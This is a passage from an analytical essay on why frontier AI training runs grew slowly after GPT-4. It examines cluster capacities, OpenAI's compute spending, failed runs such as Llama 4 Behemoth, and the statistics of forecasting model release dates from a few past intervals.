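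Lockwood has seen more of this work than most critics of scaling, and he says his account mixes facts with extrapolation and opinion. His description of chips fresh off the production line doesn't fit GPT-4.5, whose run began about 19 months after H100s started shipping. His evidence that developers now prefer short runs on moderate clusters comes from a couple of dozen training runs, and he doesn't say whether any were by leading developers. He wrote in May 2026, four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

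### Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Grok 4 is one of two other large models often added to the case against scale. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, because money is easier to get than good algorithms. If he is right, xAI was a young company using compute to catch up with rivals who had better methods, and Grok 4 doesn't show what those rivals would have gained from the same compute.

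Meta's Behemoth is even weaker evidence about scale, because Meta seems to have made serious mistakes. Patel and colleagues believe four things went wrong:

- To save memory, Meta split long texts into fixed blocks, and the first words in each block had little access to what came before. This hurt the model's ability to follow a long chain of reasoning.
- Behemoth is made of many sub-networks called experts, each of which handles only some of the words. Meta changed the rule for matching words to experts partway through training, which left the model worse than one trained on the second rule from the start.
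- The team also switched its source of web text during the run and struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates.
- Nobody had properly tested some of the design choices in smaller models first.

Meta could still use Behemoth to train its smaller Llama 4 models by distillation, but the failure supports one part of Lockwood's argument. A company deciding on a giant run has to allow for the risk of failure, which Behemoth and the early attempts at Orion suggest was high. Even if scaling works whenever the engineers get everything right, this risk makes several smaller runs more attractive.

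### Replies to the verdict on GPT-4.5

One reply is that GPT-4.5 was unfinished. OpenAI released it without reasoning training, and the models that clearly beat it on mathematics and coding all had that training. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason, so a larger base model should make a better reasoning model. Levie expected adding reasoning training to a larger model to be very powerful.

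Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because OpenAI did not release a reasoning version. A sceptic can ask why it didn't, if the combination was so promising. Epoch AI's explanation, that the experiments would have taken too much time and compute, is plausible, but it would mean that OpenAI again chose the route that needed less time and compute. The lack of a release supports the view that chips had other good uses more strongly than the view that larger models had stopped improving.

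Most people also compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong model, GPT-4o, which had two years of better methods and probably nearly twice GPT-4's compute. The increase in compute from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was therefore only about 5.5-fold. Karpathy did compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, and wrote in notes quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that everything was "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. But he remembered the same difficulty two years earlier, at a hackathon to find questions on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. The gains from a half-version step may always have been hard to pin down at first.

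GPT-4.5's price also looks less shocking when compared with the original GPT-4's. Its output cost 2.5 times as much, which is about right if a tenfold increase in compute makes a model roughly three times larger. This comparison is a good defence of scaling as a way to improve models, but a poor one of GPT-4.5 as a product, because customers in 2025 could buy GPT-4o or o3-mini instead, and GPT-4.5 had to be worth the extra money.

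Finally, OpenAI had little hardware to run GPT-4.5 on. Quartz reported that Altman said at launch that the company was "out of GPUs" and had to offer the model to its $200-a-month subscribers first. GB200 racks, which could have run such a model much more cheaply, were only beginning to arrive. If that was the main problem, GPT-4.5 was released too early for its hardware, and its failure belongs with the argument about how long it takes to install enough machines to serve a model.

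These replies are enough to reject the claim that scaling had stopped working, but they don't show that a bigger model was worth selling in early 2025.

### Consequences for the base rate

GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each came out about three years after Nvidia announced the chip used to train them. That pattern is the best argument for a regular cycle, but if companies held back for their own reasons, the pattern is partly a coincidence.

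Developers may have had better uses for their chips than a bigger training run. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-3 and GPT-4, it had few users to serve and no reasoning models to train, so it had little else to spend chips on. After 2023 both uses competed with the next big run, which should have made the wait longer than before. But companies also had far more money, which should have made it shorter, and OpenAI's preparation time did fall from 23.5 months to 14. The wait could have been its usual length because these two changes roughly cancelled out, and a forecaster has no reason to expect that to happen again.

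Disappointing results would affect the dates differently, because a company learns of them only after paying for much of the run. They could have lengthened the wait for GPT-4.5 only through the earlier run that reportedly fell short. If that run had gone well and Microsoft had received its model in mid-2024, the wait after GPT-4 would have been 15 or 16 months instead of 23.5. The failed attempt would then account for the other eight months, and someone who extrapolated from chip dates would have been right by accident. This rests on anonymous sources and on the mid-2024 date, which is hard to reconcile with a run that began in May 2024.

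The wait for GPT-5 was similar to the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. OpenAI seems to have chosen GPT-5's release date because of its competitors, and its size based on what it could post-train in time.

The accounts also lead to different forecasts. If work on reasoning only displaced pretraining temporarily, larger runs should resume once post-training becomes expensive, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5. If larger runs aren't worth their cost, forecasters can still use the chip cycle to predict when the next giant cluster will open, but not how large a model its owner will train there. Lockwood expects owners to use the extra chips to finish moderately sized models in days instead of months.

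## Whether a much larger run was possible before late 2024

The two cases differ on what developers could have trained in 2023 and the first half of 2024. If no company had enough chips for a run with five or ten times GPT-4's compute, the advantages of smaller models hardly mattered then, because a larger run wasn't possible. Any company that did have enough chips chose to use them for something else. Public information about the clusters of those years is enough to settle part of the question.

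### How many chips a larger run needed

An H100 running for 120 days at 40% of its 16-bit speed does about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that rate, a run with three times GPT-4's compute needs about 15,000 chips, five times needs 25,000, ten times needs 51,000 and a hundred times needs 510,000. A three-month run would need a third more chips. The hundredfold figure is lower than the 800,000 H100s mentioned earlier because these assumptions are fairly generous.

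Training in 8-bit numbers would reduce the number of chips needed. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that developers training trillion-parameter models were reaching 35% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit peak. At that rate, 8-bit training is 1.75 times as fast as 16-bit training at 40% of peak, so a tenfold run would need about 29,000 chips.

### Who had chips in 2023

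*Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. Nvidia could have sold far more in 2023, but there was a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that mounts a finished chip beside its memory. The older A100 still provided most of the computing power in AI supercomputers that year, and the H100's share didn't pass half until July 2024.

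Microsoft, which built OpenAI's clusters, accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. If it received the same share of the H100s, it got about 95,000 that year. A training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, in 16-bit precision, would have taken more than half of them, and Microsoft also needed chips for its own products and cloud customers.

OpenAI has disclosed that its total computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2024 figure into the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000. Including its share of the other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and an A100 about 930. By the same method, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 must have been roughly between the equivalent of 68,000 H100s, if it used only A100s, and 138,000, if it used only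 H100s.

| Training compute | H100s for 120 days | Share of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2023 | Share of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× GPT-4 | 15,000 | 11–22% | 4% |
| 5× GPT-4 | 25,000 | 18–37% | 7% |
| 10× GPT-4 | 51,000 | 37–74% | 13% |
| 100× GPT-4 | 510,000 | 370–740% | 130% |

These shares are averages over all the chips OpenAI used, across many sites. A training run needs chips that can work together, so the size of the largest clusters matters more.

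### The clusters

The table shows how much computation the best-known clusters could have done in three to four months at 40% of their 16-bit speed, and what their owners trained on them.

| Cluster | Chips | Possible FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, part of one cluster, by early 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 5–7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4–3.2× | Llama 3 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta, one whole cluster, by early 2024 | 24,000 H100s | 0.75–1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6–4.7× | – |
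| Google, several sites, 2023 | 57,000–77,000 TPU v4s | 5–9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3–4.2× | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 0.5–1 × 10²⁶ |
| Microsoft, one Goodyear building, date not public | 32,000 H100s | 1–1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.7–6.3× | Perhaps GPT-4o, 1–5 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Colossus, first stage, September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 3.1–4.1 × 10²⁶ | 15–20× | Grok-3, 3–4.6 × 10²⁶ |

#### Meta and Llama 3 405B

Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in March 2024, and aimed to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on at most 16,000 of one cluster's chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak. At that speed, the whole run would take about 67 days. If Meta had used all 24,000 chips for 120 days at the same speed per chip, the run would have reached about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4's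 compute.

Meta used less than two-fifths of the compute this one cluster could have supplied in four months. The paper describes 405 billion parameters as roughly the right size "for our training budget", which suggests that Meta set the budget before choosing the model's size.

Equipment failures don't seem to be what kept Meta from a much larger run. The run it did was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day stretch, about once every three hours, and faulty hardware caused most of the unplanned stops. But the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to make a significant intervention only three times.

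Failures would have been a bigger worry on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Patel and Nishball calculated that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a new cluster of that size would lose its first link after about 26 minutes. They wrote that most leading developers could recover by copying the lost data from other chips' memory, but that smaller firms still restarted from a saved copy of the model.

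In 2023, Amazon's cloud business also announced clusters about the size of Meta's, with 20,000 H100s each, though it didn't make clear whether all the chips were on one campus. In about three months, such a cluster could do three times the compute used to train GPT-4.

#### Google and Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google, which depended less on Nvidia, took the middle step that OpenAI skipped. It trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on its own TPU v4 chips and announced the model in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes "a large fleet" of these chips in pods of 4,096, spread over several data centres, but does not give the total. Outside estimates range from about 57,000 chips (14 pods) to the 77,000 that The Information reported.

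Each TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion FLOP/s, so a fleet of this size would do 5 to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three to four months at 40% utilization. Google may have done better than 40%, since PaLM, an earlier Google model, ran at 57.8% of the hardware's peak for 50 days, according to *TPU v4* (2023). At that rate, 77,000 chips could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. Published estimates of Gemini Ultra's actual compute range from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.4 to 4.8 times GPT-4's, and all of them rest on guesses about the fleet, the length of the run or the model's test scores.

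Even the bottom of that range counts against the view that hardware ruled out every larger model. Google wasn't waiting for the H100, and it may have produced 2 million TPUs of all kinds in 2023, though *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the public data on this as very limited.

Gemini Ultra also shows that a developer didn't need to fit all its chips on one site. Its pods trained the model in lockstep over Google's own network between data centres. The run's goodput, the share of time spent on useful progress rather than recovering from faults, reached 97%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 93% for the later Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several pods of 8,960 newer chips in more than one data centre. OpenAI couldn't train across data centres until it had adapted its training software for GPT-4.5.

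#### Microsoft's site at Goodyear

Microsoft's Goodyear site matters most for OpenAI, but public information about it is poor. Outside estimates put about 100,000 H100s there, in three buildings of roughly 32,000 each. A four-month training run in one building could use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit, a little over six times GPT-4's compute. In 8-bit, at the 35% utilization that Patel and Nishball report, it could use 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times GPT-4's compute.

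If OpenAI had had the first building at the start of 2024, a tenfold run in 8-bit would have taken 110 days and finished in April. With five and a half months of post-training and testing, as for GPT-4.5, the model would have come out in early October. In 16-bit the run would have taken 190 days, a little longer than any on record, and the release would have come in late December.

GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, two to five months after these dates. Using the first large cluster as soon as it opened might therefore have shortened the wait for the tenfold step by a few months at most. The October date is also within the period when a tenfold model would have been expected from the field's trend. But the calculation assumes an opening date that Microsoft hasn't published, and if the building opened in spring 2024, using it immediately would have saved no time.

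#### xAI, Colossus and Grok-3

xAI had the first 100,000 H100s of its Memphis cluster, Colossus, running by early September 2024, after about four months of construction. It added another 100,000 chips in 92 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that by March 2025 the hardware had cost $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts.

xAI finished pretraining Grok-3 by January 2025, so most of the run must have taken place on the first 100,000 chips. In the four months available, they could have done about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶. A member of xAI's team put Grok-3 at ten times the compute of its predecessor, which would make it about 3 × 10²⁶. Either way, Grok-3 used roughly 14 to 22 times GPT-4's compute, and xAI released it about five months after the cluster opened.

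xAI, a young company, converted an old factory to house Colossus in four months, so construction time alone can't explain why richer companies took so long. But xAI did this in 2024, when the 100,000 chips it used were about 5% of Nvidia's H100 shipments for the year. In 2023 the same order would have been 20%, and Nvidia had many large customers waiting.

### Was there always spare capacity?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Taken at face value, this means that someone could have trained a model with ten times the compute at any point during the lull.

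The ratio overstates what any one developer could do. The researchers counted each machine's speed in whichever number format made it fastest, which gives an H100 twice the speed it has in 16-bit training. The largest machine and the largest run often belonged to different companies. The dataset also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true ratio could be quite different.

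The comparison does show that the gap between available hardware and the largest training runs was not new. In January 2019 the US government's Summit supercomputer had 27,648 V100s. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they could have done 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times what GPT-3 needed more than a year later. Summit was a shared machine for science, and nobody had a reason to devote it to a language model. A forecaster in 2023 should therefore have expected developers to leave much of the existing hardware out of their largest runs, as they had before. The idle capacity during the lull isn't evidence that companies had lost faith in scale.

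### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI used its computing budget in 2024, starting from investor documents from September 2024 that reporters saw. The documents projected $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

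| Use | Spending, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | about 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | about two-thirds |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | about a quarter |

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the first row. Its run cost about $390 million at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, run length and price per chip, and between $130 million and $1.2 billion at the extremes. The share for running models is well below the 44% in the estimate quoted earlier, which may be partly because Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

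Final runs took up so little of the budget that money clearly wasn't the constraint, but OpenAI couldn't just run fewer experiments and use those chips for a larger run. Experiments can run at different times on small groups of chips, whereas a single large run needs tens of thousands of chips in linked clusters for months.

It also seems normal for final runs to take a small share of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had just gone public. They estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders, but three estimates with wide error margins aren't enough to confirm that. These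 percentages are shares of spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

Another important limitation of Epoch AI's method is that it counts only models that OpenAI released, so a large run that failed, or a model that OpenAI decided not to sell, would appear in the table as research. The $4.5 billion could include the unsuccessful early attempts at Orion that the press reported. A run the size of GPT-4.5's would cost less than a tenth of that amount.

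### What hardware ruled out and what it allowed

Hardware limits ruled out a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Even if OpenAI had devoted every chip it was using at the end of 2024 to training for four months, at 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed, it would have reached only about 76 times GPT-4's total, and it would have had to shut down ChatGPT. Google's AI division, DeepMind, was in no better position. Epoch AI's central estimate of DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2024 is the equivalent of 420,000 H100s, though the range is very wide, from 214,000 to 775,000.

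A training run with ten times GPT-4's compute was possible in principle before the middle of 2024, but it would have used a large share of OpenAI's computing capacity. At the end of 2023, that share would have been between a third and three-quarters. If capacity grew steadily during 2024, the share had fallen to between a fifth and a third by the middle of the year, around the time GPT-4.5's run was under way. Josh You thought that using half of a company's chips for one run would be irresponsible, and by that standard OpenAI began its run not long after it became reasonable to do so. This supports the schedule view, though an earlier start at Goodyear might have saved a few months.

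Training a model with three to five times GPT-4's compute was possible from the second half of 2023. It would have needed 15,000 to 25,000 H100s, and several companies had clusters of that size or were about to open them. Google probably trained such a model, and Meta could have done so on the cluster it used for Llama 3 405B. The run would have used 11 to 37% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, and 4 to 7% a year later. Chip availability therefore can't explain why OpenAI released no such model in 2024. Either OpenAI chose not to, or it had a failed run that it hasn't disclosed.

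### What OpenAI could disclose

It is also possible that OpenAI took the middle step with GPT-4o. Epoch AI's range for that model, 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an outside estimate. If OpenAI trained it in one Goodyear building for three months, the total would have been about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4's. The model could still have been small if the extra compute went into training on more text. In that case, much of the lull in training compute never happened, and OpenAI only stopped making its models larger. Nothing public rules this out, because GPT-4o's speed and price can be used to estimate its approximate size but not how much text it was trained on.

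Three facts would settle most of what remains uncertain: GPT-4o's training compute, the date when OpenAI first had about 30,000 H100s working together, and the size and dates of any large run it abandoned before GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu found that stock-market filings were their best source on compute spending, and they hope for more when OpenAI and Anthropic go public. But such filings give annual or quarterly totals, so an abandoned run could stay hidden in the research budget.

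## Whether so few intervals can support a forecast

In March 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could know how many H100s the company would have a year later. An outsider trying to guess the date of the next much larger model had four announcement dates, which give three intervals of 248, 469 and 1,020 days. There are several reasonable ways to forecast from them.

| Rule | Days after GPT-4 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
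| Repeat the shortest wait | 248 | 17 November 2023 |
| Take the average | 579 | 13 October 2024 |
| Repeat the last wait | 1,020 | 28 December 2025 |
| Double the last wait | 2,040 | 13 October 2028 |

The forecasts span nearly five years, and the three intervals alone give no reason to prefer one rule over another. GPT-4.5 came 716 days after GPT-4, and GPT-5 came 877 days after it. Both waits were longer than the average interval and shorter than the last one.

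The doubling rule fits the past intervals well. The interval between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was 1.9 times as long as the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2, and the interval between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was 2.2 times as long as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A LessWrong post from late 2023, *when will gpt 5 come out prediction markets vs extrapolation*, extended the pattern to project a GPT-5 release at the beginning of 2029. The post compared this date with prediction markets, which expected GPT-5 much sooner. Forecasters on one of them, Manifold, gave a 62% chance that it would appear before 2025.

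Other people got slightly different dates from the same rule. In February 2025 a LessWrong commenter got 20 September 2028. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, got 14 July 2028, the result of starting at eight months and doubling three times. That commenter joked about an "extremely precise algorithm" with "n = 4", but four models give only three waits.

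### A range instead of a date

Statisticians would give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability. WPI's *Predicting a Future Observation*, a handout from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, derives the usual formula:

range = average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past values, s measures their spread, and t is a multiplier from a table. Putting the three waits directly into the formula gives an 80% range of −287 to 1,445 days. The lower end is impossible because it would put the release of GPT-4's successor nine months before GPT-4's.

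Working with logarithms avoids this. A base-10 logarithm is the power to which 10 must be raised to give a number. On this scale, equal ratios between waits become equal distances, and every result converts back to a positive number of days. The calculation then assumes that the three waits are independent draws from one distribution and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

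1. The logarithms of 248, 469 and 1,020 are 2.394, 2.671 and 3.009.
2. Their average is 2.691. Ten to that power is 491, so the median forecast is 491 days, and the next model is as likely to come before that as after.
3. The logarithms differ from their average by −0.297, −0.020 and 0.317. The squares of these differences add up to 0.189. Dividing by two (one less than the number of waits) and taking the square root gives a spread, s, of 0.308.
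4. The average is itself only an estimate from three waits. Multiplying the spread by √(1 + 1/3), or 1.155, allows for that and gives 0.355.
5. The spread is an estimate too, and a poor one. For an 80% range from three values, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives a multiplier of 1.886. The product is 0.670.
6. Ten to the power 0.670 is about 4.7. Dividing 491 days by this factor gives 105 days, and multiplying gives about 2,300.

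The 80% range, counted from GPT-4's announcement, runs from late June 2023 to late June 2029, with the median in July 2024. Nearly any outcome fits that range, including GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on day 1,269. A 95% range would run from 15 days to 45 years.

Much of this width comes from having so few cases. If a forecaster knew that the true median was 491 days and the true spread was 0.308, the multiplier would fall to 1.28 and the 80% range would shrink to 198–1,218 days. That range is still almost three years wide because OpenAI's waits varied a lot.

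The bell curve is also a guess, since three values are too few to show the shape of a distribution. WPI warns that this assumption would be risky even with a larger sample, because the forecast is for a single future value rather than an average.

A cruder method does not use the curve. If the next wait is as likely as any of the three past waits to be the longest of the four, it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 1,020 days. By the same reasoning, it has a one-in-four chance of being shorter than 248 days and an even chance of falling in between. To get an 80% range this way, a forecaster would need nine past waits, which means ten whole-number GPT models.

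### Taking the doubling seriously

Both methods ignore the order of the waits. Someone who believes in the doubling will object that the order matters most, but random draws would still come in increasing order one time in six, which is too often for the order to show a trend.

If the forecaster accepts the trend anyway, the best straight line through the logarithms of the three waits misses none of the waits by more than 5% and puts the next model 2,021 days after GPT-4, in September 2028. Because the fit is so close, the 80% range is much narrower than before, from March 2027 to October 2030. GPT-4.5 came out two years before the start of that range, and GPT-5 came out 19 months before it.

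The more precise forecast was wrong, and the vague one was right mainly because it ruled out so little. Neat patterns are also easy to find in three numbers. dogesator pointed out that GPT-2 had 5 authors, GPT-3 had 31 and GPT-4 had about 180, then extended this roughly sixfold growth to 1,080 people for GPT-5, more than the 800 or so dogesator believed OpenAI employed.

### When part of the wait has passed

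A forecast made in March 2023 needs updating if no successor has appeared a year later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the rule for doing this, which consists of ruling out every duration shorter than the time already elapsed, then scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%.

On the curve worked out above, a wait had a 62% chance of lasting more than a year. After a year with no release, the median moves to day 785, because half of that 62%, or 31% of all waits, would last longer than that.

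| Days already waited | Chance of waiting this long, as seen in March 2023 | Median total wait, in days | Median still to go, in days | 80% range for the total wait, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 491 | 491 | 105 to 2,300 |
| 365 | 62% | 785 | 420 | 425 to 3,980 |
| 548 | 45% | 1,046 | 498 | 611 to 6,160 |
| 715 | 35% | 1,336 | 621 | 788 to 9,350 |

On day 715, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, this method put the median forecast in November 2026, with a one-in-ten chance that the wait would last past October 2048. The median remaining wait was about 200 days longer than it had been on the first anniversary of GPT-4's release.

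This follows from knowing so little, though it looks absurd. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that things with longer pasts can tend to have longer futures even when their chance of ending at any moment is constant or rising, provided nobody knows how large that chance is. A forecaster with only three waits doesn't know how long a typical wait is, and a long silence is a sign that the typical wait is long.

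The lull is also some evidence for the pessimists. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would never release a much larger model. By the end of 2024 it still had not released one, which was certain if the pessimists were right and had a 38% chance, on the curve above, if they were wrong. The forecaster should therefore raise the 10% to about 23%. The wait justified more doubt about scaling, but not the conclusion that it had failed.

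### Which past cases count

Forecasters of construction projects have worked on this problem for decades, usually with reference class forecasting. They collect similar past projects, work out how the outcomes were distributed, and then adjust the result for anything unusual about the new project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, say that 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to start. They had data on 274 hydro-electric dams, so they could estimate probabilities directly from past outcomes. To leave only a one-in-five chance of overspending, a dam's planners would have to raise the initial budget by 104%.

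Three GPT release intervals are far below that minimum, and the obvious remedy is to look for more cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises choosing a class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable". These aims conflict, which is a serious problem. *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010), a post on a personal blog, explains that probabilities change with the criteria used to sort the cases, and that nobody can be certain which criteria are right.

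Canadian dams in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data ran 41% over budget on average, compared with 99% elsewhere. The figures varied so much that the difference could have been chance, so Flyvbjerg and Budzier used dams from every country to forecast costs. Canadian dams also ran 13% over schedule, compared with 43% elsewhere, and that difference was statistically significant. A forecaster applying the same test to a Canadian dam's schedule would have to consider using only the 19 Canadian cases, fewer than the recommended minimum.

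Whether to measure intervals by model names or by steps in compute matters just as much for the GPT series. A commenter on the late-2023 LessWrong post wrote that "The GPTs aren't natural kinds", meaning that OpenAI can give the next number to any model it likes. Users of Polymarket, a betting site, similarly worried about how a bet would be settled if GPT-5 came out under another name.

A forecaster can count tenfold increases in training compute instead. Using the middle of the estimates given earlier, a tenfold increase took about 200 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2, 200 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 550 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The same six steps give a median of 282 days for the next tenfold increase, with an 80% range of 79 to 1,003. GPT-4.5's 716 days are inside that range, but a wait at least that long had a 15% chance, compared with 35% when counting by name.

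The lull looks unremarkable by one measure and fairly unusual by the other. Neither measure is clearly better, because names depend on marketing and the compute figures rely on two early steps that OpenAI could not repeat.

The intervals between GPT models can be measured from announcement to announcement or from the end of one training run to the end of the next. Flyvbjerg and Budzier insist that every case in a class, including the one being forecast, must use the same starting and finishing points. People discussing GPT-4 often break this rule. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the waits would grow much less steeply without the roughly eight months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before release. But subtracting testing time only from GPT-4 mixes two kinds of interval. Another commenter doubted that the testing was a delay, since OpenAI might have needed the time to make the model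 useful.

The doubling pattern depends on using announcement dates. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 about nine months after announcing it. If GPT-2 is dated from its full release, the three waits become roughly 17, 6 and 33 months, and the pattern disappears.

dogesator's recollection was that training began around March 2020 for GPT-3 and in June 2022 for GPT-4, about 27 months apart. Another 27 months would put the start of the next large run in September 2024. GPT-4.5's run probably began that May, so by this count OpenAI was early. But this reference class contains one case.

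Counting models from Google, Meta and xAI would add cases, but the companies differ in money, hardware and skill, and their release dates aren't independent. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month. Both were trained on H100s, which their developers had waited for in the same queue, so they shouldn't be counted as two separate confirmations of a two-year wait.

A list of released models, whether from one company or many, also leaves out the failures. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* says that a reference class should include unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones. A full count of attempts to build the next model would include the Arrakis model that OpenAI scrapped, the Opus model that Anthropic trained but held back, and any failed early attempt at GPT-4.5, but most of these have no public dates.

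Some projects have no useful reference class. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that reference class forecasting doesn't apply to reactors whose designs differ radically from earlier ones. It also says that the method runs into trouble when there are too few comparable projects, as with dismantling old nuclear plants. GPT-5 was arguably a different kind of project from GPT-4, because there were so many new demands on OpenAI's chips after 2023.

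### Are chips a better guide?

The longest interval between GPT releases before the lull was four times the shortest. The lag from a chip's announcement to its flagship model was 1,114 days for the V100 and 1,034 for the A100, a difference of 8%.

There are good reasons for chip dates to be steadier. Nvidia designs each generation for the whole market and announces it at a planned event, so one customer's change of mind doesn't move the date. The lag after the announcement is mostly manufacturing, construction and installation, which take a long time however eager the customer is. A company can postpone a model for many more reasons, including a rival's release or a poor test result.

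With only those two lags, the method above gives a median of 1,073 days for the H100 and an 80% range of 880 to 1,309 days. Counted from the H100's announcement, the range runs from August 2024 to October 2025, and GPT-4.5 came out on the median date. The range spans 14 months, compared with six years for the GPT waits. But two cases are thin evidence. They make the multiplier for a 95% range 12.7, which widens the forecast to July 2023 through November 2028. The narrow 80% range also depends on the two lags being close together, which may have been luck.

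Under this forecast, the chance of waiting until the end of 2024 was about 73%, so a forecaster who began with a 10% suspicion about scaling should have raised it only to 13%.

The GPT waits and the chip lags both allow for a release in 2025, but they share most of their dates, so their agreement can't count as a second confirmation. The wait between two models equals the time between their chips' announcements plus the change in the lag from chip to model. Nvidia announced the A100 1,100 days after the V100, and GPT-4 followed its chip 80 days faster than GPT-3 had followed its own, so the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was 1,020 days. The H100 came 677 days after the A100, and GPT-4.5's lag was 39 days longer than GPT-4's, so the wait between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was 716 days.

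The three GPT waits aren't independent either, although the six-step calculation assumes they are. If OpenAI had announced GPT-3 a hundred days later, the wait before it would have been 569 days and the wait after it 920.

Forecasts that cite several kinds of evidence can have the same problem. dogesator's forecast cited both Murati's remark and the expected supply of Blackwell chips. But Murati presumably knew when OpenAI's chips would arrive. If so, her remark and the chip forecast were both based on the same delivery schedule.

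### When a mechanism can replace a count

Caves was arguing against a rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who claimed that anyone could forecast how long a thing will last from its present age alone. In one of Caves's counterexamples, a prisoner is in a room where a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and it shows that 20 have passed. The prisoner knows, without having seen any other timers, that exactly 10 minutes remain. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more minutes and a one-in-five chance of more than 80.

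Those who think the lull was on schedule can answer all the arithmetic above by saying that having only three past waits doesn't matter, because they know OpenAI had to wait for enough H100s. This reply is fair, but it works only if two things are true.

A forecaster needs estimates of how long each step takes that don't come from the waits the steps are meant to explain. dogesator's estimate of GPT-4.5's training run is independent in this way, because it came from satellite images of a particular building. The claim that chips take about three years to become models is not, because it is derived from the same handful of dates. A forecaster can be fairly sure how long a training run takes, since Epoch AI had 95 past runs to compare. But preparation takes up most of the wait, and there are only two figures for that stage.

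The developer also has to want the larger model as soon as the hardware allows it, because hardware sets only the earliest possible date. For a hundredfold step, that date was enough for a forecast, and for a tenfold step it was roughly right. But a model with three times GPT-4's compute was already possible in late 2023, so a forecaster who knew about the chips would have expected a release that never came.

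A forecast based on a well-understood mechanism can still fail if it depends on a step nobody has done before. The LessWrong calculation that put GPT-5 in November 2025 was wrong about the GB200 racks, which nobody had used to train a large model at the time.

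## What happened when the Blackwell clusters were ready

OpenAI completed a very large training run on GB200 racks in 2026, so that year is a test of the schedule view. If developers had only been waiting for hardware, their largest runs should have grown again soon after the new clusters opened.

### The forecasts

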